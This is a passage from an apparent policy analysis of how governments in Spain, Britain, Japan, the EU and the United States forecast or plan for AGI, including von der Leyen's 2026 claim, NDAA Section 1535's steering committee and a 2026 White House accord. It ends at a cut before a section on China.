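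That was a fair summary of the evidence in 2021, and more careful than the Spanish claim about most experts. But if the arrival of AGI was unclear, it might or might not exist by 2040, and the chapter describes only a 2040 without it. In that scenario, AI applications improve healthcare, transport, education and crop yields, people and machines commonly work in teams, and countries retrain their workers to limit unemployment. The analysts warn that the time needed to develop and deploy a technology is shrinking from decades to years, but they don't apply this warning to AGI.

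No later edition has corrected this. On 20 August 2025 ODNI (2025) announced a reorganisation under Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence. She abolished the Strategic Futures Group, whose main job was to write *Global Trends*, and her team rejected its draft of the 2025 edition. In a *Fact Sheet* on the changes, ODNI alleges, without giving examples, that the draft broke professional standards of analysis to push a political agenda contrary to the president's national security priorities.

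Others dispute that account. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that the reports had ever had a political agenda, according to Straight Arrow News in *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Former officials told the New York Times that the material on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. Neither explanation mentions AI, so the loss of an official American view on AGI seems to be a side effect.

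The last edition of *Global Trends* therefore predates ChatGPT. A future president could revive the series, but intelligence staff used to spend months preparing each edition under the outgoing administration so that it was ready soon after the next president took office. A president who wanted a report in early 2029 would have no team or draft to start from. There would also be fewer staff to borrow. Axios reported in *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) that the reorganisation would leave ODNI with about 1,300 staff, down from nearly 2,000 in February 2025. American agencies may well study AGI in classified work, but outsiders can't use that work to test their own plans.

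### British defence planning to 2055

The Spanish and American reports look ahead to 2040, a period that covers only about a fifth of the probability the expert panel gives to AGI. The same is true of the 2024 trends report from ESPAS, a network through which the European Union's institutions share their foresight work. A horizon of 2055 would cover nearly half, assuming the probability rises steadily between the panel's dates of 2050 and 2065.

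The British Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024) covers the period to 2055, 15 years beyond the Spanish study, but its scenarios don't include AGI. It is the seventh edition of a series that began in 2003, and the ministry's in-house think tank wrote it after consulting more than 10,000 people around the world. Like the other British foresight documents, it carries a notice that its findings are not government policy, and it starts from the premise that predicting the future is impossible. Even so, when the report was published, the ministry expected it to be an important body of evidence for the Strategic Defence Review, the government's reassessment of the armed forces.

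The report lists AI among the forces driving change and says it will affect "virtually every area of human endeavour". It also predicts that societies and economies will depend more and more on AI and automation. It then describes five pathways to a future world order, none of which depends on AGI. In one, existential threats such as climate change and a lethal pandemic push states to cooperate. In the other four, the current system endures, China builds a rival order, a regional war ends globalisation, or states lose control to companies, cities and criminal networks.

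Each pathway comes with a list of events that would suggest the world was heading that way, which the Government Office for Science does not provide. The lists contain 41 events in total, including a Russian victory in Ukraine, new members joining NATO and the renminbi becoming the leading global currency. Three concern who regulates technology or sets its standards, and none concerns how capable AI has become. If AI matched expert programmers and analysts in 2030, a defence planner using these lists would find no event that corresponded to it.

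The design of the scenarios explains much of this. The Ministry of Defence built them from a model introduced in the previous edition, published in 2018. The model has two scales, one for whether states or other actors hold power and one for whether they cooperate or compete. Technology enters only through its effects on power, so AGI would fit the model fairly easily. A government that controlled the only AGI would tend to concentrate power, while AGI that anyone could download might disperse it. Either case could have been the basis for a pathway.

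The full report comes closer to AGI in its chapter on information and technology, which discusses AI that writes its own code or develops itself. The chapter describes this as "not an implausible development" in the longer term. It would first revolutionize computer games, according to the chapter, and then change how people interact with computers. In the 2026 British scenarios, the same ability starts rapid, self-reinforcing progress in AI. The chapter gives no year for self-developing AI, although it estimates that fusion power might reach the market by 2035 to 2040 at the earliest.

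Two parts of the British government worked from very different assumptions about AGI. In 2023 the Government Office for Science placed AGI by 2030 at the edge of what was plausible. A year later, the defence ministry published five pathways to the 2050s, none of which included AGI. Neither document is policy, so nobody had to reconcile them, and an official who used both would have had to choose between them on AI.

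### Asking experts for a year

Spain's foresight office described what most experts believe without citing a survey of them. The Japanese government, by contrast, has run a national Delphi survey of experts about every five years since 1971, and the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) now carries it out. A Delphi survey puts the same questions to a group of experts at least twice. After the first round, the organisers show everyone how the group answered, and each expert can keep or change their answer. The main advantage over a committee is that nobody has to argue with a senior colleague in public.

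NISTEP gives its experts a list of several hundred possible technologies and asks in what year each will work and in what year society will be using it. The British scenarios treat these two dates as one. Suppose Japanese experts expected AI to be able to prepare a company's tax return unaided in 2032 and most firms to rely on it in 2038. A finance ministry would then know it had about six years between the two dates to change its audits and retrain its inspectors.

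The method has weaknesses for a subject like AGI. Experts who see the group's answers tend to move towards the middle, so the final spread can look narrower than the real disagreement. A median year also leaves out anyone who answered "never" unless the organisers count them. Most of the items are specific applications, so the survey is better at dating separate abilities than general intelligence. Five years is also a long time between surveys. The experts who answered the 2019 edition had not seen ChatGPT or the other systems that have since led forecasters to revise their dates.

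## The European Commission's 2025 claim about human-level reasoning

On 20 May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the Annual EU Budget Conference that she expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026. A few months earlier, Spain's prime minister had written that AGI probably won't arrive this century. The Commission is the EU's executive body and proposes its laws and budgets, so its president's beliefs about AI can influence both. But the speech had no legal force, and the claim took up only two sentences of it.

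### An example in an argument about money

*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025) argues that the EU's next seven-year budget should be more flexible. Negotiators designed the current one in 2019 and 2020 and committed 90% of the money in advance. Von der Leyen considered the flexible part, less than 4%, far too small.

AI was her first example of what those negotiators hadn't foreseen. At the time, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but the Commission now expected this "already next year", meaning 2026. She added that nobody could know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget.

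The argument doesn't depend on the 2026 date, because the next budget covers 2028 to 2034 and the EU would spend none of it until after 2026. The size of the revision is more relevant. If an expected date can move by 24 years within five years, a government should avoid fixing its spending around any date, including the new one. But that reasoning holds only if the date moved because the technology had changed, not because the Commission had started listening to different people.

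### The disclosure, the letter and the reply

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for its evidence through a freedom of information request. The Commission eventually provided statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI, according to *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025).

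On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter to von der Leyen from scientists in Europe, Britain and North America. *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (MLex, 2025) puts the number of signatories at 73. The letter's opening, reproduced in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (peberanek, 2025), dismisses the three executives' remarks as marketing "driven by profit-motive and ideology". The signatories thought that repeating the remarks damaged the Commission's credibility and fed a speculative bubble. They asked von der Leyen to retract the statement, check companies' claims about AI carefully and seek impartial scientific evidence. A week later the letter had more than 200 signatures, according to two of its supporters in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025).

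A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the following year. According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, the spokesperson said the point was that progress had outpaced older forecasts and that plans shouldn't depend on predictions made five or ten years earlier. The spokesperson said responsible planning meant preparing for different scenarios instead of guessing the future.

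That is a sensible principle, and close to the British Government Office for Science's reason for writing scenarios. Von der Leyen, by contrast, had said "we expect" and given one year rather than describing several possible futures.

### What "approach human reasoning" could mean

The word "approach" makes the claim almost impossible to score. It sets no threshold, so a supporter could count any impressive result and a critic could point to any remaining failure. (Some of the coverage removed the ambiguity by changing the verb. In MLex's summary, von der Leyen had claimed that AI would "reach" human-level reasoning.)

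"Reasoning" is also narrower than general intelligence. It is one of the ten faculties in Google DeepMind's framework. A system could equal most people at reasoning and still be unable to learn a job.

The claim was too cautious if "human reasoning" only means doing well on hard problems with checkable answers. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, two months after the speech. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a report by RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, notes that the same generation of systems also ranked among the top competitive programmers. But it also describes models that failed to notice a fourth stripe on an Adidas logo and couldn't reliably run a small vending-machine business. Someone who takes "human reasoning" to include common sense and long-term planning would have called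 the claim premature in 2025.

The Commission's reply supports a weak reading of the claim, but the comparison with 2050 only makes sense on a strong one. Forecasts from around 2020 that gave dates near 2050 were about transformative AI, or AI that could do nearly everything people can. In a well-known model from that year, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated a chance of about 47% that such AI would arrive by 2050. Von der Leyen therefore seems to have compared an old date for something like full human-level AI with a new date for something easier to achieve.

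The speech could have made a fair comparison, and a stronger case, by using Metaculus forecasts. In 2020 the site's median forecast for AGI was about 50 years away, or roughly 2070. By late 2024 it was 2031, on the site's stricter definition. That shift of nearly four decades is larger than the one in the speech, and citing it doesn't require anyone to accept the 2026 date. Metaculus forecasters may be wrong about AGI too, but the Commission could have used their forecasts to show how much expectations had changed without relying on anyone who sells AI.

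### Were company leaders a fit source?

Amodei, Huang and Altman all had money at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI need investors to pay for ever larger models, and Nvidia sells the chips those models run on. The signatories were right that this calls for suspicion, but the statements could still be true, because the people who run AI companies see new models before anyone else.

Negele and colleagues note that leaders of major AI companies had predicted AGI within roughly two to five years, that these estimates suffer from selection and incentive effects, and that the same people had been comparatively accurate about earlier jumps in capability. They cite a review by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, who thinks the leaders are probably too optimistic, though perhaps by several years rather than decades. Even taken at face value, two to five years from May 2025 is 2027 to 2030, so the company leaders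 as a group gave later dates than the Commission's president, although the particular statements the Commission collected may have given earlier ones.

An official who wanted to use such statements could name the speakers, give their dates less weight and compare them with dates from people who had less to gain. Von der Leyen named no source, and by saying "we expect" she presented the executives' opinion as the Commission's own. Her audience couldn't allow for a commercial interest it didn't know about, and the source emerged only after a formal request. This objection is stronger than the one about marketing because it would apply even if the executives turned out to be right.

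The problem may not have been limited to one speech. In September 2025 Ekaterina Zaharieva, the EU's research commissioner, said that AI could raise patent filings in materials science by almost 40%. Her source appears to have been a preprint by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which was retracted in May after doubts about its veracity and a university investigation. A Commission spokesperson did not deny this, according to Science|Business. The ICCL also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, after finding a link generated by ChatGPT in a Commission response to a request for documents. According to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*, the Commission answered that staff use AI under human oversight. Two doubtful claims and one bad link are a small sample, but the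 Commission could have checked the claims quickly.

### Did the scientists have better evidence on timing?

Most of the letter's argument concerns the quality of evidence, and a scientist can reject a claim about 2026 without predicting another year. The signatories went further, stressing that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*.

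If "human-level" means matching people across most kinds of thinking, those who doubted the Commission's claim were right about 2026. The best public trend at the time was METR's series of task horizons, which track the length of software tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with 50% success. Starting from o3's two hours and doubling every seven months, the best models' horizon would have reached about 15 hours by the end of 2026. That would have been a large advance in software work, but a 50% chance of completing two days of programming is far from general human ability.

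"No empirical data" is too strong as a statement about AI progress in general. The same trend, measured by an independent evaluator, was evidence that AI was improving quickly at work people find difficult. Claude Opus 4.6 also reached 12 hours in February 2026, so AI got most of the way to the 15-hour mark early.

There was no scientific consensus that AI was unlikely to match human intelligence before 2050, although *Scientists Challenge von der Leyen's AI Timeline Claims in Open Letter*, an online summary of the dispute posted by saubeidl, refers to one. In a 2023 survey that Negele and colleagues cite, the median AI researcher gave "high-level machine intelligence" about a 25% chance by the early 2030s and a 50% chance by the 2040s. These figures are rough, because the researchers gave inconsistent answers and had repeatedly underestimated near-term progress. Still, predicting "not before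 2050" was overconfident, as was predicting "next year".

The bubble argument is also weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. Investors can pay far too much for AI companies even if the technology goes on to change the economy, as they did with internet companies before the dotcom crash.

### The claim in October 2026

With less than three months of 2026 left, the narrow version of the claim has clearly come true. AI does well on difficult mathematics, programming and science. The September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra suggests that leading models also now rely less on written-out steps.

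The broad version of the claim still has little official support. On the British Government Office for Science's middle path, AI doesn't match an average person at most cognitive tasks until 2029 or 2030, and most independent forecasters also expect AGI after 2026.

The Commission was right that older forecasts had become too slow, but it had poor grounds for its date, as its critics said. By June 2026 von der Leyen was talking about the pace of AI development. After a G7 meeting with AI executives, she wrote that it was exponential, according to ICTbusiness' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*. A claim about pace is easier to defend than a date, but much less useful for drawing up a budget.

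### AGI in the AI Continent Action Plan

The Commission also predicted rapid progress in its AI Continent Action Plan, published in April 2025, a month before the speech. The plan sets out intended policy for building up Europe's AI industry and is not a law. In a passage that both Negele and colleagues and Shrishak and Birhane quote, the Commission expects the next generation of frontier models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)", which it describes as handling complex and diverse tasks and "matching human capabilities".

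The passage implies a timeline but doesn't give a year. Leading companies have been releasing a new generation of models every year or two, which would put the next one in 2026 or 2027. The word "towards" weakens the claim, since a model can be a step towards AGI and still be far from it. It is therefore unclear whether the Commission expects AGI within two years or only better chatbots.

Shrishak and Birhane argue that this kind of speculation has harmful consequences. The EU wants to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years, or by about 2030 to 2032. Data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, and 48% of the electricity in the Dublin and Meath area in 2023. Much of the new capacity would be useful even if AGI took decades, because firms also need computers to run ordinary AI. But if Europe builds for AGI in the early 2030s and demand falls short, it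 will still have the buildings, the power lines and the emissions.

### The proposed budget for 2028 to 2034

The budget proposal carries less of this risk. In July 2025 the Commission adopted a €2 trillion plan. Von der Leyen called it more strategic and flexible than its predecessors in *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*. Euronews (2025) reported that the plan would cut the number of spending programmes from 52 to 16 and leave some of the money unallocated. National governments and the European Parliament must agree to it before it takes effect.

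American tariffs and sabotage of infrastructure were among the shocks behind the proposal, and von der Leyen had already had to ask national leaders for extra money halfway through the current budget. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away could support unallocated funds for those reasons alone. Flexibility makes it harder for regions and research institutes to plan, since they don't know what they will receive, but that problem has little to do with the date of AGI.

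Unallocated money is also a limited form of preparation, because someone still has to decide when to spend it and on what. If AI began to replace large numbers of office workers in 2031, the Commission could quickly fund retraining only if courses, teachers and a way of finding the affected workers already existed. A flexible budget shortens the wait for money but not the rest of the lead time.

### A range from outside the Commission

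Negele and colleagues offer the kind of evidence the speech lacked. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work, and conclude that it could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, "or even earlier". RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations started the work themselves and paid for it from their own income and philanthropic gifts, and it is not an official EU document.

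They reviewed about 300 papers, reports and industry analyses between July and November 2025, then looked at timing in two ways. One was to collect existing forecasts, including a 2023 Epoch AI review that combined many earlier forecasts of transformative AI or AGI and gave more weight to those its staff trusted more.

| Forecasts in the Epoch AI review | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
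| Based on explicit models | 8% | 27% | 54% |
| Based on human judgement | 25% | 57% | 88% |

A straight line between the first two dates gives about an 18% chance by 2040 from the models and 41% from human judgement. In both cases, AGI was more likely than not to arrive after 2040. These figures are probably too low because they predate the rapid progress since 2023, but they show that the range of 2030 to 2040 covers years in which AGI is a serious possibility, not necessarily the most likely years. Negele and colleagues call it one plausible scenario rather than a precise forecast, though a minister who sees only "2030 to 2040" could easily miss that.

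The other approach was to look for a bottleneck in computing power, data or algorithms that would stop progress before AGI. The volume of training data had grown about 3.6-fold a year. Computing power had grown fivefold a year, and better algorithms added a threefold annual gain. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 15-fold a year in "effective" computing power.

Electricity is the main physical limit on this growth, as in the OECD paper. AI data centres could need 68 gigawatts worldwide by 2027, slightly more than Poland's generating capacity. Negele and colleagues cite experts who still expected training runs about 1,000 times larger than those of 2025 before 2030. At fivefold growth a year, that would take 4.3 years, or until about early 2030. The forecast therefore holds only if growth does not slow, although Negele and colleagues consider a slowdown plausible.

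On data, they think training by trial and error may make up for the shortage of new human-written text. The obstacle, again, is that skills may not carry over to other work. For example, an assistant trained to file American taxes might struggle with European ones. Algorithms are the hardest input to predict because AI might speed up its own development. One theoretical study they cite gives a 40% chance that automated research could compress three years of progress into four months, but researchers interviewed in 2024 disagreed substantially about the timing and speed.

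They found no limit that would clearly prevent AGI in the near term. This is evidence against the view that AGI is impossible before 2040, but it can't show that more computing power and data would produce AGI. They accept this and treat the exercise as a check on the forecasts. They also restricted their core review to publications in English, which would leave out the Spanish text of *HispanIA 2040*.

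### Preparing Europe

Negele and colleagues judge Europe's readiness by how well its governments understand frontier AI, how strong its position in the industry is, and how well its policies would hold up. They find Europe lacking in all three. European models trail American and Chinese ones by six to twelve months. Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, against roughly 75% in the United States. Its strongest source of leverage is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips, but using that leverage could provoke Europe's allies.

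The paper's finding about understanding helps explain the speech. Europe has no leading AI company of its own, so its policymakers often depend on outsiders for information and have trouble assessing technical claims. The paper cites von der Leyen's remark as a sign that AGI has entered political debate, not as evidence about when it will come. This distinction matters because an executive's prediction can look better supported each time an official repeats it.

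Under one proposal, the Commission's president would order an AGI Preparedness Report modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. Someone with political authority and technical credibility would lead it, finish within months and present the results to the EU's heads of government. The report would cover how Europe can gain economically without becoming dependent, how societies can prepare for rapid change, and what kind of international rules to seek. It would also separate the EU's tasks from those of national governments, because defence and intelligence are mostly national responsibilities.

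Another report could become a substitute for action, and the paper acknowledges that readers may prefer concrete measures. It responds that mistakes in either direction would be serious, since Europe could invest too early or fail to secure access to AI it turns out to need. An official study would also have to define AGI and publish its sources, which alone would improve on the speech. It would be more useful if it also gave probabilities for its range and named the developments that would change them.

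Such a study would need information from inside the companies, and the Commission has had trouble getting it. According to The Decoder, European authorities had very little insight into Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whereas the British AI Security Institute was able to test it. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model. Anthropic had held four or five meetings with officials without discussing access, according to *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (Landauro, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three companies whose leaders had supplied the 2026 date, were therefore also deciding how much of their technology the Commission could examine.

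Some of this may change as the EU enforces its AI Act, the law that regulates AI systems sold in Europe. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit for advanced models, is adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Companies must document certain information, and the Commission can interview their staff during investigations. The new employees will enforce the law rather than forecast AGI, but they could tell Commission speechwriters what the models can do.

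## Deadlines and targets in the United States and China

Most of the leading AI laboratories are American or Chinese, but neither country's main AI plan gives a year for AGI. Both governments set deadlines for committees, reports and tests, and dated targets for the share of people using AI, but these dates don't necessarily show when either government expects AGI.

Most of these dates are poor clues to what a government expects, because a year in an official document can belong to a forecast, a target or a legal deadline. "AI will be able to run a warehouse by 2030" is a forecast, and it is wrong if AI can't do so by then. "Half of all warehouses should run on AI by 2030" is a target. The government wants that result, but may have set the figure high to push officials. "The transport department shall report on AI in warehouses by 2030" is a legal deadline, which the department can meet even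 if it reports that warehouses haven't changed.

Targets and deadlines are weak evidence of when a government expects AGI. Suppose preparing for early AGI costs *C* and would avoid a loss of *L* if AGI did come early. Preparing is worthwhile when the probability *p* of early AGI satisfies *p* × *L* > *C*, so a government that prepares has shown only that it thinks *p* is above *C*/*L*. That threshold is 0.01% for a $1 million committee that might avoid $10 billion of damage, and 10% for a $100 billion crash programme that might avoid $1 trillion. Expensive measures are therefore much better evidence of a belief in early AGI than cheap ones, though governments also spend money to please voters or allies.

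### The call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission, which The Washington Times (2024) describes as "congressionally chartered", advises Congress on relations with China, but its recommendations are not binding. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, this was the top recommendation of 32 in the commission's annual report.

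The commission's definition of AGI has two different thresholds. AGI systems would be at least as good as people "across all cognitive domains", and they would also beat the sharpest human minds at every task. An AI that matched an ordinary person in every domain would meet the first threshold but fall far short of the second. Both thresholds are harder to meet than the definition in the British glossary.

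The recommendation gives no year, but its comparison to the Manhattan Project loosely implies one. The project tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, about three years after the US Army took charge of the work. A similar pace from late 2024 would produce AGI around the end of 2027. The comparison is weak because physicists in 1942 already had estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need, and nobody has an equivalent calculation for AGI.

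A crash programme also makes little sense unless a rival might build AGI first, and critics said at the time that the commission had little evidence that China was racing to do so. The recommendation shows that an official advisory panel took early AGI seriously enough to propose wartime-scale spending, but not that Congress or the president agreed.

### An adviser who expected AGI "this year"

Some outside advice was more definite about timing. The Special Competitive Studies Project is a private think tank on technology and national security, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, its six-page memo of January 2025 to the incoming president, Donald Trump, urges the United States to dominate "the AGI Presidency". The phrase suggests that AGI would arrive before Trump's term ended in January 2029.

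The memo never states that date. Its one explicit prediction is earlier, with "the next level of AGI" expected "this year", meaning 2025. A footnote refers to the levels defined by Morris and colleagues, which place the chatbots of 2023 one level below Competent AGI. Read literally, the memo therefore predicted that something close to AGI, as the British glossary defines it, would arrive by the end of 2025, four or five years earlier than in the middle British path.

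The evidence for the claim is poor. One source in the footnotes is a blog post by Sam Altman of OpenAI, who wrote that AI agents might join the workforce in 2025 and that his company knew how to build AGI, but gave no year for AGI itself. The other is a magazine article about the coming "AGI presidency" by Ylli Bajraktari, who heads the Special Competitive Studies Project, the organisation that made the claim. The two citations could be mistaken for independent forecasts of AGI in 2025.

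Some of the memo's recommendations depend on the early date more than others. It proposes a steering committee that would work for only six months and report directly to the president, modeled on the committee that started American weapons research in 1940. It also proposes a cluster of AI computers on a military base near Washington, with a general in charge of construction so that it is built quickly. Both proposals would make little sense if AGI were expected in 2045. A bank for long-term investment in power and computing, or better protection against the theft of AI models, would be useful even if AGI arrived much later.

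### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. As a policy statement, it directs federal agencies' work but does not bind companies or Congress. A White House fact sheet from November 2025 describes it as nearly a hundred federal actions to speed up American innovation, build AI infrastructure and lead in international diplomacy and security.

The plan sets no year for AGI and doesn't use AGI as a milestone. Its goal is for the United States to win a race with other countries, and a country can be ahead whatever level AI has reached. The introduction compares the coming changes to an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once. This amounts to an expectation of transformative AI, but nobody can later check whether it was correct because it has no date.

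One of the plan's smaller proposals, a research hub in the Department of Labor, comes closer to strategic foresight. The hub would study AI's effect on jobs and plan for scenarios with different levels of impact. This resembles the British approach, but the plan sets no planning horizon for the hub, and a scenario for 2028 would call for very different retraining schemes from one for 2040.

In November 2025 the administration applied the Manhattan Project comparison to the Genesis Mission, a programme that uses government data and supercomputers to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The commission had asked for a programme to acquire AGI, which is not an aim of the mission.

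### The Pentagon's steering committee

Congress addressed AGI in its annual defence policy law, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026. President Trump signed it on 18 December 2025, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law* (2025). Section 1535 requires the defence secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and its members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services and several under secretaries.

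The law gives the committee six tasks, which appear in full in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), a copy of the text in an online archive of AI laws:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and controlling AI more advanced than any that exists, including AI that approaches or achieves AGI
- analyse the forecast path of technologies that could lead to AGI, from leading models and agents to brain-inspired computing and new chips
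- assess where adversaries are heading with AI, including any pursuit of AGI
- study how advanced AI in military networks would affect future commanders
- develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing advanced AI, with limits on misuse, ways for people to override it, and measurable goals
- analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI and develop defences

The section uses the term AGI four times without defining it, though it does define "innovation ecosystem". Lawfare, a publication on national security law, also notes the missing definition and suggests a common one, in which AGI means AI that could automate most of today's jobs that require human thinking. The committee can adopt that definition or a stricter one, which would put the arrival of AGI at a later date.

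Congress had a definition available in the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), a separate bill in which Senator Mike Rounds had proposed the committee in July 2025. It defined AGI as AI with the "potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". This is close to the British glossary's definition, but "potential" makes it looser, because someone could argue that an existing model has the potential to reach human level after more training. The enacted section keeps the bill's timetable and much of its wording, with several changes.

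| | Rounds's bill, July 2025 | Section 1535, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Definition of AGI | Yes | None |
| Technology to analyse | Current path of AI towards AGI | Forecast path, across "multiple time horizons" |
| Adversaries | Progress towards the goal of AGI | Uses of AI, including any pursuit of AGI |
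| Resources | New ways to pay, such as purchase commitments and loan guarantees | Money, staff and infrastructure in broad terms |
| Human control | Ethical and policy limits | Also human decision-making and the ability to override AI |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |

The bill treated AGI as something the Pentagon would need to adopc, while the law treats it as one possible result of more advanced AI. This weakens any inference that Congress expects AGI soon. However, the law requires more analysis of timing than the bill did, because the committee must examine a forecast path as well as a current one, over more than one period. The committee could meet this requirement without naming a year, but it would be hard to do the analysis well without at least one early and one late scenario for AGI's arrival.

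The dates in the law concern the committee's work. The defence secretary had to set it up by 1 April 2026, and the deputy secretary has to report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The report must be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. The committee's authority ends on 31 December 2027.

The committee's end date doesn't mean that Congress expects AGI by the end of 2027. Legislators often set end dates so that committees don't continue longer than needed. This one may disband too early, since even Daniel Kokotajlo's short timeline puts the Automated Coder in 2028. Unless Congress extends the committee, the Pentagon will probably need another group to update the policy when AGI gets close.

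It isn't clear whether the committee exists. *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that the Pentagon had set it up or that it had met. The commentary points out that the law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either step, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that the Pentagon missed the deadline. In March, Senator Jim Banks wrote to the defence secretary to request a staff briefing on the plans within 60 days.

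Basumallik and colleagues think such committees can push a department into action but see several ways this one could fail. It has no staff or budget of its own. Its members are among the busiest people in the Pentagon and may send subordinates who lack the authority to settle disputes. At one meeting a quarter, it might hold only three or four before it reports. If the report is late or thin, Congress has few direct remedies beyond letters, hearings and requests for briefings.

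Even a mediocre report could be valuable, because the United States has had no new public edition of *Global Trends* since 2021.

### Legal deadlines and the pace of AI

Other sections of the act better show how fast Congress expects AI to change. Section 1533 requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses. A team has until June 2027 to develop it, and the Pentagon has until January 2028, just over two years after the act became law, to apply it to its major AI systems. If the best models' task horizons double every seven months, they will grow about elevenfold in those two years, and if they double every four months, about seventyfold. A framework that suits the models of 2025 could be badly out of date by the time the Pentagon applies it.

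Congress may have had a good reason for the long deadline. Basumallik and colleagues acknowledge that the work is difficult and that legislators sometimes give agencies too little time. They also note that new leading models come out many times a year. Congress left the detailed performance thresholds to the team, and a law that set them itself would age even faster.

The executive branch has set much shorter deadlines. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to update their purchasing rules to bring in the most advanced models quickly. The Pentagon was therefore due to have rules for buying AI faster about eight months before it had a standard way to assess the technology. In a strategy memo in January, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect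 alignment".

Hegseth's memo shows a preference for speed, but this does not imply that he expects AGI soon. Buying today's models quickly is sensible for a defence secretary who expects AGI in 2028, and also for one who thinks that existing AI is useful and that China is adopting it faster.

### "Super intelligence" by executive order

Timelines have been harder to infer from American government documents since 29 September 2026, when President Trump ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order applies to correspondence, public communications and other documents that are not statutes, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The White House wanted a term that captured the technology's potential and "rapidly advancing capabilities".

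Forecasters usually reserve "superintelligence" for a milestone beyond AGI, but the order applies the term to much more ordinary systems. For now, it means the same as "artificial intelligence" in federal law, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Under that definition, software that sorts an agency's mail can count as super intelligence. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts find the term "more aspirational than accurate".

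The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a legal definition, which only Congress can enact. The Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* explains that an executive order cannot amend a statute, so agencies will write "super intelligence" in their own documents while the laws they administer still refer to AI. The steering committee's report on AGI could easily use "AI" in its title and "super intelligence" in its text, and leave AGI undefined.

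On the same day, six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. They lead or represent Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The one-page accord is voluntary. It commits the companies to four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

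Crowell & Moring's account of the accord gives no date for any AI capability or for having the auditors in place. The nearest thing to a schedule is a statement that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law. That phrase does not bind the government, and it is consistent with believing that AGI is two years away or thirty. The controls respond to dangers that companies already face, such as models that break into outside computer systems.

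On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Clayton, who leads the force, is the Director of National Intelligence and runs the office that abolished the *Global Trends* team in 2025. The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Accounts of the announcement mention no expected date for AGI or any other capability.

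The 120 days, counted from the announcement, end on 1 February 2027, one day after the steering committee's report is due, so the United States could have two new official accounts of where AI is heading by early February. The law requires the Pentagon's steering committee to consider AGI and its report to be public, but places neither requirement on the other group. If the Pentagon has followed the law, the two groups share a member, Emil Michael, who is one of the force's leaders and holds a post that comes with a seat on the steering committee.

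### China's dated goals

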